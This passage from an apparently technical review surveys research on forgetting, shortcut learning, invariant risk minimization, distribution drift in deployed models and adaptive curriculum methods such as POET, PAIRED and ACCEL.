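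How much old data to keep also depends on how the tasks change. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' mathematical model, it is best to keep data from every task if the tasks stay within a bounded region, from only the current task if they move steadily in one direction, and from a limited number of recent tasks if they wander at random. In one simulation of random wandering, the best number was 173 tasks when each lasted one step, 17 at ten steps and 2 at 100, so the learner did best with roughly the last 170 to 200 steps of data in each case. At 1,000 steps per task, only the current task was worth keeping. These results measure only performance on the current task, so a developer who needs a model to keep its old abilities, including a model that goes on learning after release, has a reason to retain old data even where this analysis favours dropping them.

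How much a network's features should change during training also depends on the data. In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) varied a constant that controls this change. Near 0 the network mostly recombines the features it started with, and at 1 it learns new ones freely. More feature learning always lowered the test error when all ten CIFAR-10 classes were available together. When the classes came in successive groups, the error was lowest with the constant at about 0.1, and forgetting rose sharply above that. High levels of feature learning helped only when successive tasks were very similar. Making the network wider reduced forgetting only if it also reduced feature learning, which may be why earlier studies disagreed about whether larger networks forget less.

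### Does reinforcement learning forget less than fine-tuning?

Developers often adapt a language model by supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce answers that people or another model wrote. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own current answers, so the training distribution changes with every update but stays close to what the model already does.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two methods on mathematics, chemistry and tool-use tasks, with dozens of settings for a 3-billion-parameter model. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. The researchers link forgetting to

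E_x[KL(π₀ ‖ π)]

which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from π₀ to π, averaged over questions x from the new task. In the language models, a curve based on this quantity explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

They tested the idea on a small network that had to label images of digits as even or odd, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. The curve explained 96% of the variation in this test. They also worked out which correct labels required the smallest change from the original model. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage seems to come from the answers a model trains on rather than from the algorithm.

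Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using models of up to 8 billion parameters. Training on the model's own current answers did much to reduce forgetting, while removing the explicit penalty on moving away from the original model made little difference in most cases. Supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each epoch, but generating them only once, before training, was not enough. In simulations, however, the version of reinforcement learning they tested caused slightly more forgetting than supervised fine-tuning when the model was a single bell curve that had to move from old knowledge to new. It caused less when the model had separate peaks for the two, which the researchers consider closer to a real language model.

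Two papers from 2026 weaken both the explanation and the general claim. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* found that a model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its old ability even though its output probabilities had changed more. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues show that keeping these changes small on a new task's questions protects an old task only if the two tasks' questions are similar. They trained models that handle both images and text on a sequence of five recent tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Reinforcement learning caused substantial forgetting, and penalising changes in output probabilities on the current task did not reduce it. Their remedy penalises changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks.

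The strongest challenge concerns how researchers choose training settings. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to use software tools. Using a lower learning rate and smaller batches than the settings with the best tool-use score reduced that score by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points more of the model's earlier performance. They also repeated the case where Chen and colleagues had seen the most forgetting from supervised training. With different settings, supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task and caused essentially no forgetting. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but reported that it could not reach the same performance on the new task.

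Forgetting also depends on which model wrote the training answers. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model wrote the demonstrations, and fine-tuning on them caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model. Overall, the evidence suggests that on-policy data make forgetting easier to avoid, particularly when nobody has tuned the settings to prevent it. Models can avoid forgetting without such data, at least when learning one or two new tasks, and on-policy data do not prevent forgetting over a longer sequence of dissimilar tasks.

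### Why change helps in some experiments and harms in others

Faster change moved the regression transformers towards a general rule, but early change made the CIFAR-10 networks generalise worse. The two sets of experiments differ in several ways, and no study described here varied those differences one at a time, so the following explanations are conjecture.

One difference is whether the best solution stays the same as the training data change. Ridge regression works for every task list. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, however, models learned features from the early data that were good enough to reuse later but not the best for the full dataset. Changing the data may therefore help when successive datasets share a solution, and do harm when the early data favour one that is only partly useful later. The evolved circuits also fit this pattern, since varying the goals helped when the goals had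 parts in common.

Repetition could also matter. The regression transformers received fresh examples at every step, whereas the CIFAR-10 networks kept seeing the same images, which made overfitting easy. The growing dataset was smallest at the start, so its images were repeated most often then. If Igl and colleagues' result depends on repetition, replacing the repeated images with fresh ones should reduce the damage.

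A transformer that has learned ridge regression can handle a new task from the prompt without changing its weights, but an ImageNet network that moves from classifying cats and houses to classifying stop signs and school buses has to change them. A model could therefore lose plasticity and still do well on the regression tests. The ImageNet networks had also gone through about 6 million updates by their 2,000th task, while the regression runs ended after 524,000. Updates are not directly comparable between such different networks, but longer regression runs might reveal a loss of plasticity.

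Finally, the regression tasks kept changing until training ended, whereas Igl and colleagues stopped the change and trained for another 1,500 epochs. A direct comparison would involve training one transformer on quickly drifting tasks, then fixing its task list and continuing training, while training a second on that fixed list from the start. If the first transformer kept the general rule for longer than the second, early change would have had a lasting benefit. If it memorised the list as quickly as the second, the benefit would depend on continued change, as it did for the modular solutions in Kashtan and colleagues' model of evolution.

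## Why a model trained on one fixed dataset can fail when conditions change

Training on a fixed dataset avoids the forgetting that a changing stream of data can cause, but it gives the model no evidence about which patterns will last. If conditions change after release, a pattern that held in every training example can stop holding, and the developer may have been unable to predict this from the training and test scores.

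### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer well in the dataset but isn't what the task is about. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts, so the network can do well by classifying the background. It then fails on a cow standing on a beach. Test images from the same collection won't reveal the problem, because the shortcut works on them too.

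To study this under controlled conditions, the researchers modified MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicted its label only 75% of the time. Then they made each image red or green so that colour also predicted the label. How reliably it did so depended on the environment, meaning the source the image came from.

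| How often the feature predicts the label | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Both pooled | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |

Shape and colour point to different labels in 32.5% of the pooled training images. Colour is right and shape wrong in about 21% of all images (0.85 × 0.25), while shape is right and colour wrong in about 11% (0.15 × 0.75). A learner trained on the pooled data therefore does best by following colour whenever the two conflict, which means ignoring shape. This rule is right 85% of the time in training but 10% of the time at test. A rule based on shape is right 75% of the time in both.

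Real networks behaved similarly. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. The best possible rule gets 85% on fresh images from the training environments, so the network must also have memorised some of the random labels. A network given only greyscale versions got 73.5% and 73.0%, respectively. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the problem to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and ordinary training is still wrong 90% of the time once the colours flip. More data or a larger network wouldn't help, because colour is the better predictor in the pooled training data.

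### What shuffling discards

Suppose that in a second dataset, colour predicts the label 85% of the time in both training environments, instead of varying between them as in the first. Once pooled and shuffled, the two datasets have exactly the same distribution. A learner that sees only the shuffled images can't tell whether the reliability of colour varied, because shuffling discards the record of which environment each image came from.

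*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) describes an early handwriting competition in which the training digits came from census workers and the test digits from high-school students. Systems with less than 1% error on held-out census digits did much worse on the students' digits. Yann LeCun later built MNIST by including digits from both groups in the training and test sets. This made the test scores match the training scores, but it also hid the difference between the two groups' handwriting.

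The date of an example can be as informative as its writer. Thomas and colleagues tested 19 open language models on 12 datasets with dated examples. They predicted each model's score for the coming year more accurately from its score on the latest year alone than from its average over all earlier years, with an average error about a third lower.

Training the coloured-digit network on one environment and then the other would not stop it from relying on colour, because colour predicts the label better than shape in both. Adding a third environment of the same size, in which colour is right only 10% of the time, would help if all the data were shuffled together. Colour would then be right 60% of the time overall, and the network would do best by using shape. But if the third environment came last in a sequence, a network that follows recent data could learn to use colour in reverse, which is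 right 90% of the time there. The benefit comes from including data in which the shortcut fails, and presenting the environments in sequence helps only if the learner compares them.

### Searching for what stays the same

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, keeps the training environments separate and compares them to look for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them.

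Suppose that X₁ influences Y, and Y influences X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise with variance s

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ also has variance s, which differs between environments. The best linear prediction of Y from both variables gives X₁ a weight of 1/(s + 1) and X₂ a weight of s/(s + 1). With s = 10 the weights are 0.09 and 0.91, and with s = 20 they are 0.05 and 0.95. If the model uses X₁ alone, the best weight is 1 in every environment. The prediction from X₁ alone is less accurate in training, but no change to X₂ affects it, even if a broken sensor always reports X₂ as a million.

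In general, a network turns an input into features Φ, and a final classifier w turns the features into a prediction. IRM solves

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), such that w is the best classifier on top of Φ in every environment e

where R_e is the average loss in environment e. This is hard to compute, because each condition contains a minimisation of its own. The practical version fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty:

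Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

Here w scales the model's output, which makes its predictions more or less confident. The penalty is zero if no such rescaling would reduce the loss in any environment. A model that uses colour and is 85% confident fails this condition, because it should be more confident in the environment where colour is right 90% of the time and less confident where colour is right 80% of the time. A model that uses shape with 75% confidence meets the condition in every environment. The constant λ sets how much accuracy the method gives up for this consistency.

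On the coloured digits, IRM reached 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% at test, fairly close to the greyscale network. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a theoretical guarantee for linear models but had no comparable proof for nonlinear networks. The number of environments the guarantee requires grows with the number of input dimensions. The environments must also differ in the right ways, so two random halves of one dataset do not help.

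### A fair comparison with ordinary training

IRM belongs to domain generalization, a field that tries to train models on several sources, or domains, so that they work on an unseen one. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared ordinary training with eight of the field's methods, including IRM. They built a common test system, DomainBed, with seven image datasets. Each dataset contains several domains, for example photographs, sketches and cartoons of the same kinds of object. They trained on all domains but one, tested on the one left out, and gave every method the same network and the same number of attempts at finding good settings. Across 45,900 trained networks, no method beat the average accuracy of ordinary training by more than one percentage point.

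The way they chose the settings made a large difference on the coloured digits:

| Images used to choose the settings | All datasets: ordinary | All datasets: IRM | Coloured digits: ordinary | Coloured digits: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| One training domain held out at a time | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

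(The coloured-digit figures average over each of the three environments as the test domain, so they are not comparable with the 17.1% above.)

IRM had a clear advantage on the coloured digits only when the researchers used images from the test domain to choose its settings, which a developer wouldn't have before release. Models that rely on colour score well on held-out images from the training domains, so selecting on that score favours settings under which IRM's penalty has little effect.

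IRM also has less to correct in the other six datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that changing the domain in these datasets alters how the images look but probably not which label is right. This is covariate shift, and one fixed rule can in principle label the images correctly in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues had themselves expected ordinary training to do well when people label images consistently.

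Later work has mostly confirmed the DomainBed result. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports the same pattern on WILDS, a collection of datasets with realistic shifts, and in federated learning, where the data stay with their separate owners. It also cites a comparison on ten datasets in which adding unlabelled data often failed to improve on ordinary training. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) treats the DomainBed result as the reason the field now emphasizes fair evaluation, and applies the same scrutiny to models that combine several kinds of input. As of 2026, anyone who proposes a special method therefore needs to show that it beats ordinary training. Ordinary training is still not robust, however. On Terra Incognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs in which each domain is a different camera location, it scored 47.2%, and the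 best of the eight alternatives scored only 49.3%.

### Equal test scores, different models

The shortcut fits the pooled coloured digits best, but in many other datasets several solutions fit equally well. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

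In one study, researchers trained groups of models on the same data with the same architecture, changing only details such as the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Within each group, scores were almost identical on the usual test set but varied much more on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to represent a particular kind of change. The stress tests for image classifiers included pixelated and blurred photographs, and those for a system that detects eye disease included scans from a type of camera absent from the training data.

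A developer who picks the model with the best test score is therefore choosing almost at random between models that may react very differently to a new camera. A larger sample from the same source doesn't solve this if the models agree on every case in it. Stress tests can reveal the differences, but only for changes that someone thought of in advance.

### What a robust agent must know

If shortcuts fail because they depend on accidental relations, an agent that avoids such failures would seem to need causal relations instead. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. If an agent has low regret, meaning that it scores nearly as well as the best possible agent, under a large enough set of distribution shifts, then its behaviour contains all the information needed to reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal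 model specifies which variables influence which, and with what probabilities, so it can be used to predict what happens when someone changes one of them.

To see how the reconstruction works, suppose an agent bets on whether a lamp is on and scores a point if it is right. An observer tells it that a person will press the lamp's switch with probability q and will otherwise force the lamp off. If pressing the switch lights the lamp with probability p, the lamp is on with probability qp, so the best bet changes from "off" to "on" when qp passes one half. If the observer varies q and sees the bet change at q = 0.625, the observer can conclude that p = 0.8 without asking the agent about p. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.1, its bet may change anywhere between qp = 0.45 and qp = 0.55, so the observer learns only that p lies between 0.72 and 0.88. The proof uses questions of this kind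 to recover every variable that affects the agent's score. For small regret, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't change the part of the environment that its score depends on. This holds for a classifier but not for a robot that moves things. Richens and Everitt expect that they could relax it.
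- The best decision depends on the environment, so at least some shifts call for a different one.
- The agent copes with every "local intervention" and every random mixture of them. A local intervention sets or alters one variable without regard to the others, such as moving an object in an image.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that copes without being told must know at least as much.

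The result also does not apply to a few finely balanced environments where a variable has no effect on the average score. An agent that handles fewer shifts may have learned only part of the causal model.

The theorem describes what a robust agent must have learned, but it doesn't guarantee that varied training will produce one. If a dataset shows only that two variables are correlated, a learner can't tell which one influences the other without further assumptions, however much data it has. Data from a single fixed source often have this limitation. Data from before and after an intervention can show the direction of influence, which is one reason changes in the training data could help.

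Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents whose actions do affect the environment. They consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to n steps such as "reach this state, then that one". Its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. By offering the agent either-or choices between goals, an observer can estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

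√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n = 51 and 0.05 when n = 201. Agents that succeed at longer tasks must therefore have a more accurate model. The bound is weak for rare events. If P = 0.01 and n = 51, the error can be 0.02, twice the probability, so a capable agent may still know little about unusual outcomes. If an agent looks only one step ahead, provably nothing definite about these probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

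This second theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent observes fully and whose rules never change. The variety of goals pushes the agent to learn a world model, and a stationary training distribution can supply that variety. A world model learned under one set of rules could be wrong after those rules change.

### How quickly frozen language models go out of date

Thomas and colleagues measured the effect of time on language models by training a separate model, with 411 million parameters, on each year's web text from three large collections. The earliest text dates from 2013. If L(s, t) is the loss of the model for year s on text from year t, the excess loss is

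L(s, t) − L(t, t)

which compares each model with one trained on the right year. Excess loss was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly with the gap. It was also larger when a model from an earlier year met later text than the other way round. Released models always face the harder direction.

Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, compared a model trained once on news from January 2012 with one updated every month. On later news, the old model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 30% higher. They also tried to prepare a model for future text by averaging its past versions or by extending the trend in its parameters. Neither approach consistently beat the model's latest version.

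In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) found that language models gradually got worse at predicting news events as the events became more recent. They generated more than 31,000 questions from articles published between January 2020 and December 2024 and asked the models to predict the outcomes. Over that period, performance fell by an average of 21.55% on true-or-false questions and 11.33% on multiple-choice ones. Letting the models search recent articles raised their scores but did not stop the decline. Some of the decline came before the models' training data ended, so it can't all be due to events that were absent from that data.

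Other studies found no such decline. *FOReCAst* (2025) reports no systematic drop in forecasting performance as questions move further from the end of a model's training data. *Test of Time* (2025) found none in eight leading models over 26 months, on questions a language model had written from scientific papers. Rephrasing a set of programming questions also removed a decline that earlier work had reported. The models may have seen the older questions in their original wording, which would raise their scores on those questions even if they were equally skilled at newer ones.

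The type of task seems to explain part of the disagreement. *TiEBe* (2025) found that models' recall of world events was stable for 2015–2022 and dropped for 2023–2025, around the time their training data ended. A model can't recall an event that happened after its training, but its ability to reason about a text it is given may not decline at the same rate. Later data aren't always harder. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on examples from different dates, and both did worse on recent scientific citations than on older ones, but better on recent news questions than on older ones.

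### Frozen models in hospitals

Medical systems provide clearer evidence, because hospitals eventually learn what happened to each patient. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months while their parameters stayed fixed. The study measured AUROC and calibration slope. AUROC is the probability that a system predicts a higher risk for a patient who has the outcome than for one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The calibration slope is 1 when the spread of predicted risks is right, and below 1 when the predictions are too extreme.

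| System | AUROC: validation → after six months of use | Calibration slope: validation → after six months of use |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of sudden deterioration | 0.82 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.71 |
| Risk of sepsis | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.69 |
| Diagnostic support | 0.84 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.85 |
| Risk estimate from scans | 0.86 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.89 |

Calibration usually worsened first. For the deterioration and sepsis systems, AUROC barely changed in the first six months, but the calibration slope fell below 0.9. The decline was more closely associated with missing or late inputs than with changes in the patient population. This suggests that the hospital's routines altered the data, although the study can't prove that they caused the decline.

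A model's performance can appear to decline for reasons that have little to do with the model. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a system that US veterans' hospitals use to predict death or hospital admission within 90 days. They applied its original formula, fitted to data from 2016, to more than five million veterans a year. Among the 10% of patients with the highest scores, the share who died or were admitted within 90 days fell from 18.3% to 14.3% between 2016 and 2020. The researchers estimate that there were 18,288 additional false alarms over this period. They found no significant decline before the pandemic.

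Over the same years, the share of all patients with the outcome fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. That drop alone would have lowered the share of flagged patients who had the outcome from 18.3% to about 15%, even if the formula had caught the same fraction of real cases and wrongly flagged the same fraction of other patients as in 2016. Most of the decline therefore came from the outcome becoming rarer, and the formula ranked patients almost as well as before. It was still less useful to the hospitals, because they flagged just as many people but found fewer real cases.

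*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* reports that a model trained on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 had an average AUROC of 0.875 over the next six years, slightly above its score in training. Retraining it every six months would have raised this to 0.893. But the original model's average error in forecasting how many beds the hospital would need each day rose from 0.04 to 7.42, which a developer who monitored only AUROC would have missed.

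### Losing competence and serving the wrong end

In most of these hospital and news examples, the models simply became less accurate. The coloured-digit network, however, still identified colours accurately at test, after the link between colour and label had reversed. It was therefore wrong about 83% of the time, far worse than guessing, and inverting its answers would have made them right about 83% of the time.

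The difference matters more for a system that acts. Suppose a delivery robot is trained to take parcels to the post room in a building where that is the only room with a red door. If it slips on an icy floor and drops the parcel, it has lost competence. In a new building, where the red door belongs to a storeroom, it might plan an efficient route, avoid every obstacle and leave the parcel in the storeroom. Its skills still work, but it uses them for the wrong goal, like the jewel beetles that courted beer bottles. If the feedback in training was correct, this is goal misgeneralization. A count of failed deliveries would not distinguish this failure from the slip on the ice.

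Better knowledge of the world reduces the loss of competence but does not correct a wrong goal. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse of their theorem, that an agent with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions for any objective defined on the same variables. A robot that understood floors, doors and corridors perfectly could use that knowledge to reach either the post room or the storeroom. Training on many kinds of floor would prevent the falls, but to correct the destination, the robot would need training in buildings where the post room's door is not red and a red door leads elsewhere.

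## Training in environments that keep changing by design

A simulator can produce any number of buildings where the post room's door isn't red, so the developer has to decide which ones to use to train the delivery robot. The simplest method is domain randomization, which draws the simulator's settings at random from fixed ranges. For the robot, the settings might be the floor plan, the colour of each door and the friction of the floor. Researchers call one complete group of settings a level, as in a video game.

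Domain randomization can greatly reduce the errors that a network trained in simulation makes in the real world. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a network on computer-generated images to estimate a Rubik's cube's orientation. When the training images varied in lighting, camera position and texture, the network's error on a real cube was 7.8°, compared with 129° without that variation. In simulation, the error was slightly higher with the variation (6.5°) than without it (4.0°).

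But the distribution is stationary, so it doesn't adapt to what the agent can already do. Levels that the agent has mastered keep appearing at the same rate, and useful ones may be very rare. For example, a program that scatters blocks over a grid at random almost never produces something that looks like a maze.

### A loop that responds to the learner

An adaptive generator repeatedly proposes new levels, runs the agent on them to measure its performance, keeps the levels that seem most informative, and trains the agent on those. Different levels become informative as the agent improves, so the training distribution keeps changing. Methods differ mainly in how they propose levels and how they decide which ones are informative.

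Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built an early version of such a changing environment for a simulated two-legged walker. POET starts with flat ground and adds obstacle courses over time, each with its own agent. Once an agent scores at least 200 on its course, POET can make copies of the course with random changes, such as wider gaps or higher stumps. It keeps a copy only if the agent's first score there is between 50 and 300, which rules out courses that are too hard or too easy, and it gives priority to courses unlike the existing ones. POET also tries agents on one another's courses and replaces an agent when another does better.

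Wang and colleagues trained new agents from scratch on three of the hard courses that POET had solved. Solving a course requires a score of 230, but the best scores in five attempts at each were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The new agents had learned to stop in front of difficult obstacles, because they lost 100 points for falling. The comparison didn't use equal compute, since POET's agents could draw on training from other courses. It also didn't test generalization, because each agent specialized in one course.

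Later that year, Akkaya and colleagues used a simpler loop, called automatic domain randomization, to train a single agent that controlled a robot hand. The loop starts with one simulated environment and gradually widens the range of each setting, such as gravity or the size of the cube. The program picks a setting, fixes it at one edge of its current range and tests the agent. If the agent's average performance is above an upper threshold, the program moves the edge outwards by a fixed step, and if it is below a lower threshold, the program moves the edge back.

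The researchers compared this with fixed ranges chosen by hand, training both versions for just under 14 days with the same computing power. The task was to turn a block to one target position after another, up to 50 times without dropping it. In simulation, the two agents did about equally well, averaging 40.5 successes in a row with automatic ranges and 42.5 with hand-chosen ones. On the real robot hand, the agent trained with automatic ranges averaged 13.3 and the other averaged 2.7, over ten trials each.

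The automatic ranges also ended up wider, so this result could come from variety rather than change. In a second experiment, the researchers trained new agents from scratch on fixed ranges taken from four stages of the automatic method. The agent with widening ranges did well in simulation much sooner than any of these, and the wider the fixed ranges were, the longer training took. Gradual change therefore made a broad distribution easier to learn. The experiment doesn't show whether the agents with fixed ranges would eventually have caught up.

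Training on the Rubik's cube took months and used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The best agent completed a sequence of moves equivalent to solving a well-scrambled cube in two of ten attempts, and got at least halfway in six. In these attempts, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the agent never completed the sequence and got halfway in two of ten attempts.

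### Why generators maximise regret and not difficulty

POET's limits of 50 and 300 suit one kind of obstacle course, and other tasks would need different limits. A more general rule would be to look for levels where the agent does worst, but those are often impossible. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed maximising regret instead. Regret is the gap between the best achievable return in a level and the return the agent gets:

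Regret_θ(π) = U_θ(π*) − U_θ(π)

Here U_θ(π) is the return of agent π in level θ, and π* is the best possible agent for that level.

Suppose an agent in a maze receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, minus a small amount for each step, and 0 if it never gets there.

| Level | Best achievable return | Agent's average return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Short maze | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
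| Long maze | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Goal walled in on all sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A generator that minimises the agent's return picks a maze whose goal is walled in, where the agent gets 0 whatever it does and so learns nothing. A generator that maximises regret, the gap between a perfect agent's return and this agent's, picks a short maze the agent can't yet solve over a long one, because a perfect agent would score more in the short maze. Once the agent masters the short maze, its regret there falls to 0 and the generator picks the long one. Maximising regret therefore tends to produce the easiest levels that the agent can't yet solve.

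There is also a theoretical guarantee. If the agent and the generator reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its own strategy, the agent has the lowest possible worst-case regret:

min_π max_θ Regret_θ(π)

Dennis and colleagues proved that such an agent succeeds in every level where success is possible, as long as a single agent could do this and any success is worth much more than any failure. In practice, training may never reach the equilibrium.

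### Estimating regret

The best achievable return is usually unknown, so generators have to estimate regret. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, trains two agents, a protagonist and an antagonist, in the same levels. A third network designs the levels by placing the start, the goal and the obstacles one at a time. PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best return over several attempts minus the protagonist's average return. If the goal is walled in, both agents get 0, so the level designer's reward is also 0.

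PAIRED's protagonist solved 40% of trials in a hand-designed labyrinth and 18% in a hand-designed maze. Agents trained with domain randomization solved none in either. Agents trained against a generator that minimised their return solved 10% in the labyrinth and none in the maze. PAIRED's regret estimate can still be wrong, because it measures only the difference between two imperfect agents. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) found that in a car-racing game, PAIRED often produced simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist.

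Prioritized level replay needs neither a second agent nor a level designer. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, took random levels from the simulator and changed only how often the agent returned to each one. As it trains, the agent also learns to predict its future return. The method scores each level by the average size of the errors in these predictions, because large errors suggest that the agent still has something to learn there. It then chooses levels with probability

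P = (1 − ρ)·P_score + ρ·P_stale

where P_score favours levels with high scores, P_stale favours those the agent hasn't played for a long time, and ρ sets the balance. The second term is needed because old scores go out of date as the agent changes.

Jiang and colleagues (2020) compared prioritized replay with uniform sampling of the same levels. In each of 16 video games, they trained agents for 25 million steps on 200 levels and tested them on 100 unseen ones. Prioritized replay did significantly better in 10 of the games. It changed the overall proportions of the levels as well as their order, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of order. But it does show that an adaptive distribution can improve generalization without adding levels.

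Prediction errors are a rough substitute for regret, because they count good and bad surprises alike and can stay large where the outcome depends on luck. Jiang and colleagues (2021) replaced them with two closer estimates. Positive value loss counts only errors in which the agent did better than predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo compares the agent's predictions with the best return it has ever had in the level:

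(1/T) Σ_t (R_max − V(s_t))

where R_max is that best return and V(s_t) is the return predicted at step t. If the best past return is 0.8 and the agent predicts 0.3 throughout, the estimate is 0.5. A solvable level that the agent has never solved can still get a low estimate, since R_max is then low too.

They also stopped training the agent on newly drawn random levels, which they used only for scoring. The agent learned from less data but did better in unseen mazes and on tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits. Their theory suggests that this helped because training on random levels weakens the guarantee on worst-case regret. If a fraction p of training uses the levels with the highest regret and the rest uses random ones, the agent's worst-case regret at equilibrium can exceed the minimum by up to 2(1 − p) times the range of possible returns. With returns between 0 and 1, this limit is 0.1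 for p = 0.95 and 1 for p = 0.5, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1 anyway.

Random sampling rarely finds complicated levels, so *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, a method that makes small edits to levels that already have high regret. In mazes, ACCEL starts with empty rooms. After the agent trains on a level, ACCEL adds or removes a few blocks, tests the agent on the new version and keeps that version if the positive value loss is high. This works only if similar levels have similar regret.

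With the same number of parameter updates, ACCEL's agents solved 53% of trials in mazes about ten times larger than those in training. Agents trained with prioritized replay solved 25%, and those trained with domain randomization failed. ACCEL also trained a single walker to about 75% of the best possible performance across several kinds of obstacle course, almost three times the score of the next best method. ACCEL used less than 0.5% of the simulation steps that POET used.

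### When regret stops being useful

A generator that picks environments by regret can stop an agent from learning, even if it measures regret perfectly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze with the goal at the end of one arm. The agent can't see which arm it is, and receives +1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. Guessing gives 0 on average, so the regret is 1 wherever the goal is, and training can't lower it for both positions at once. In ordinary mazes the highest reward is 0.9, so regret is never above 0.9. The generator therefore keeps producing T-mazes, and the agent gets almost no practice in ordinary ones.

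The same problem appeared in a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. In some levels the agent could see which lever was correct, while in others it had to guess, with rewards and penalties ten times as large. Regret-based training used the guessing levels almost exclusively, and afterwards the agent failed even when it could see the correct lever.

Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, first trains the agent on the levels with the highest regret. It then keeps the agent's behaviour on those levels fixed and looks for the highest regret among levels that the agent can tell apart from them. An agent trained this way always pulled the correct lever when it could see which one was correct, and guessed as well as before when it couldn't. Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to show the problem. They say it has not mattered much in earlier benchmarks, partly because the usual estimates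 of regret are inaccurate.

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) measured how inaccurate these regret estimates are. They collected 2,500 simulated robot navigation levels with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. One estimate, maximum Monte Carlo, rose slightly with the success rate and had no correlation with how much the agent could still learn from a level. Another, positive value loss, did only a little better. As a result, agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. When several robots had to navigate together, the regret-based methods did no better than domain randomization.

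Rutherford and colleagues proposed a simpler score. If the agent solves a level with probability p, the level's learnability is

p(1 − p)

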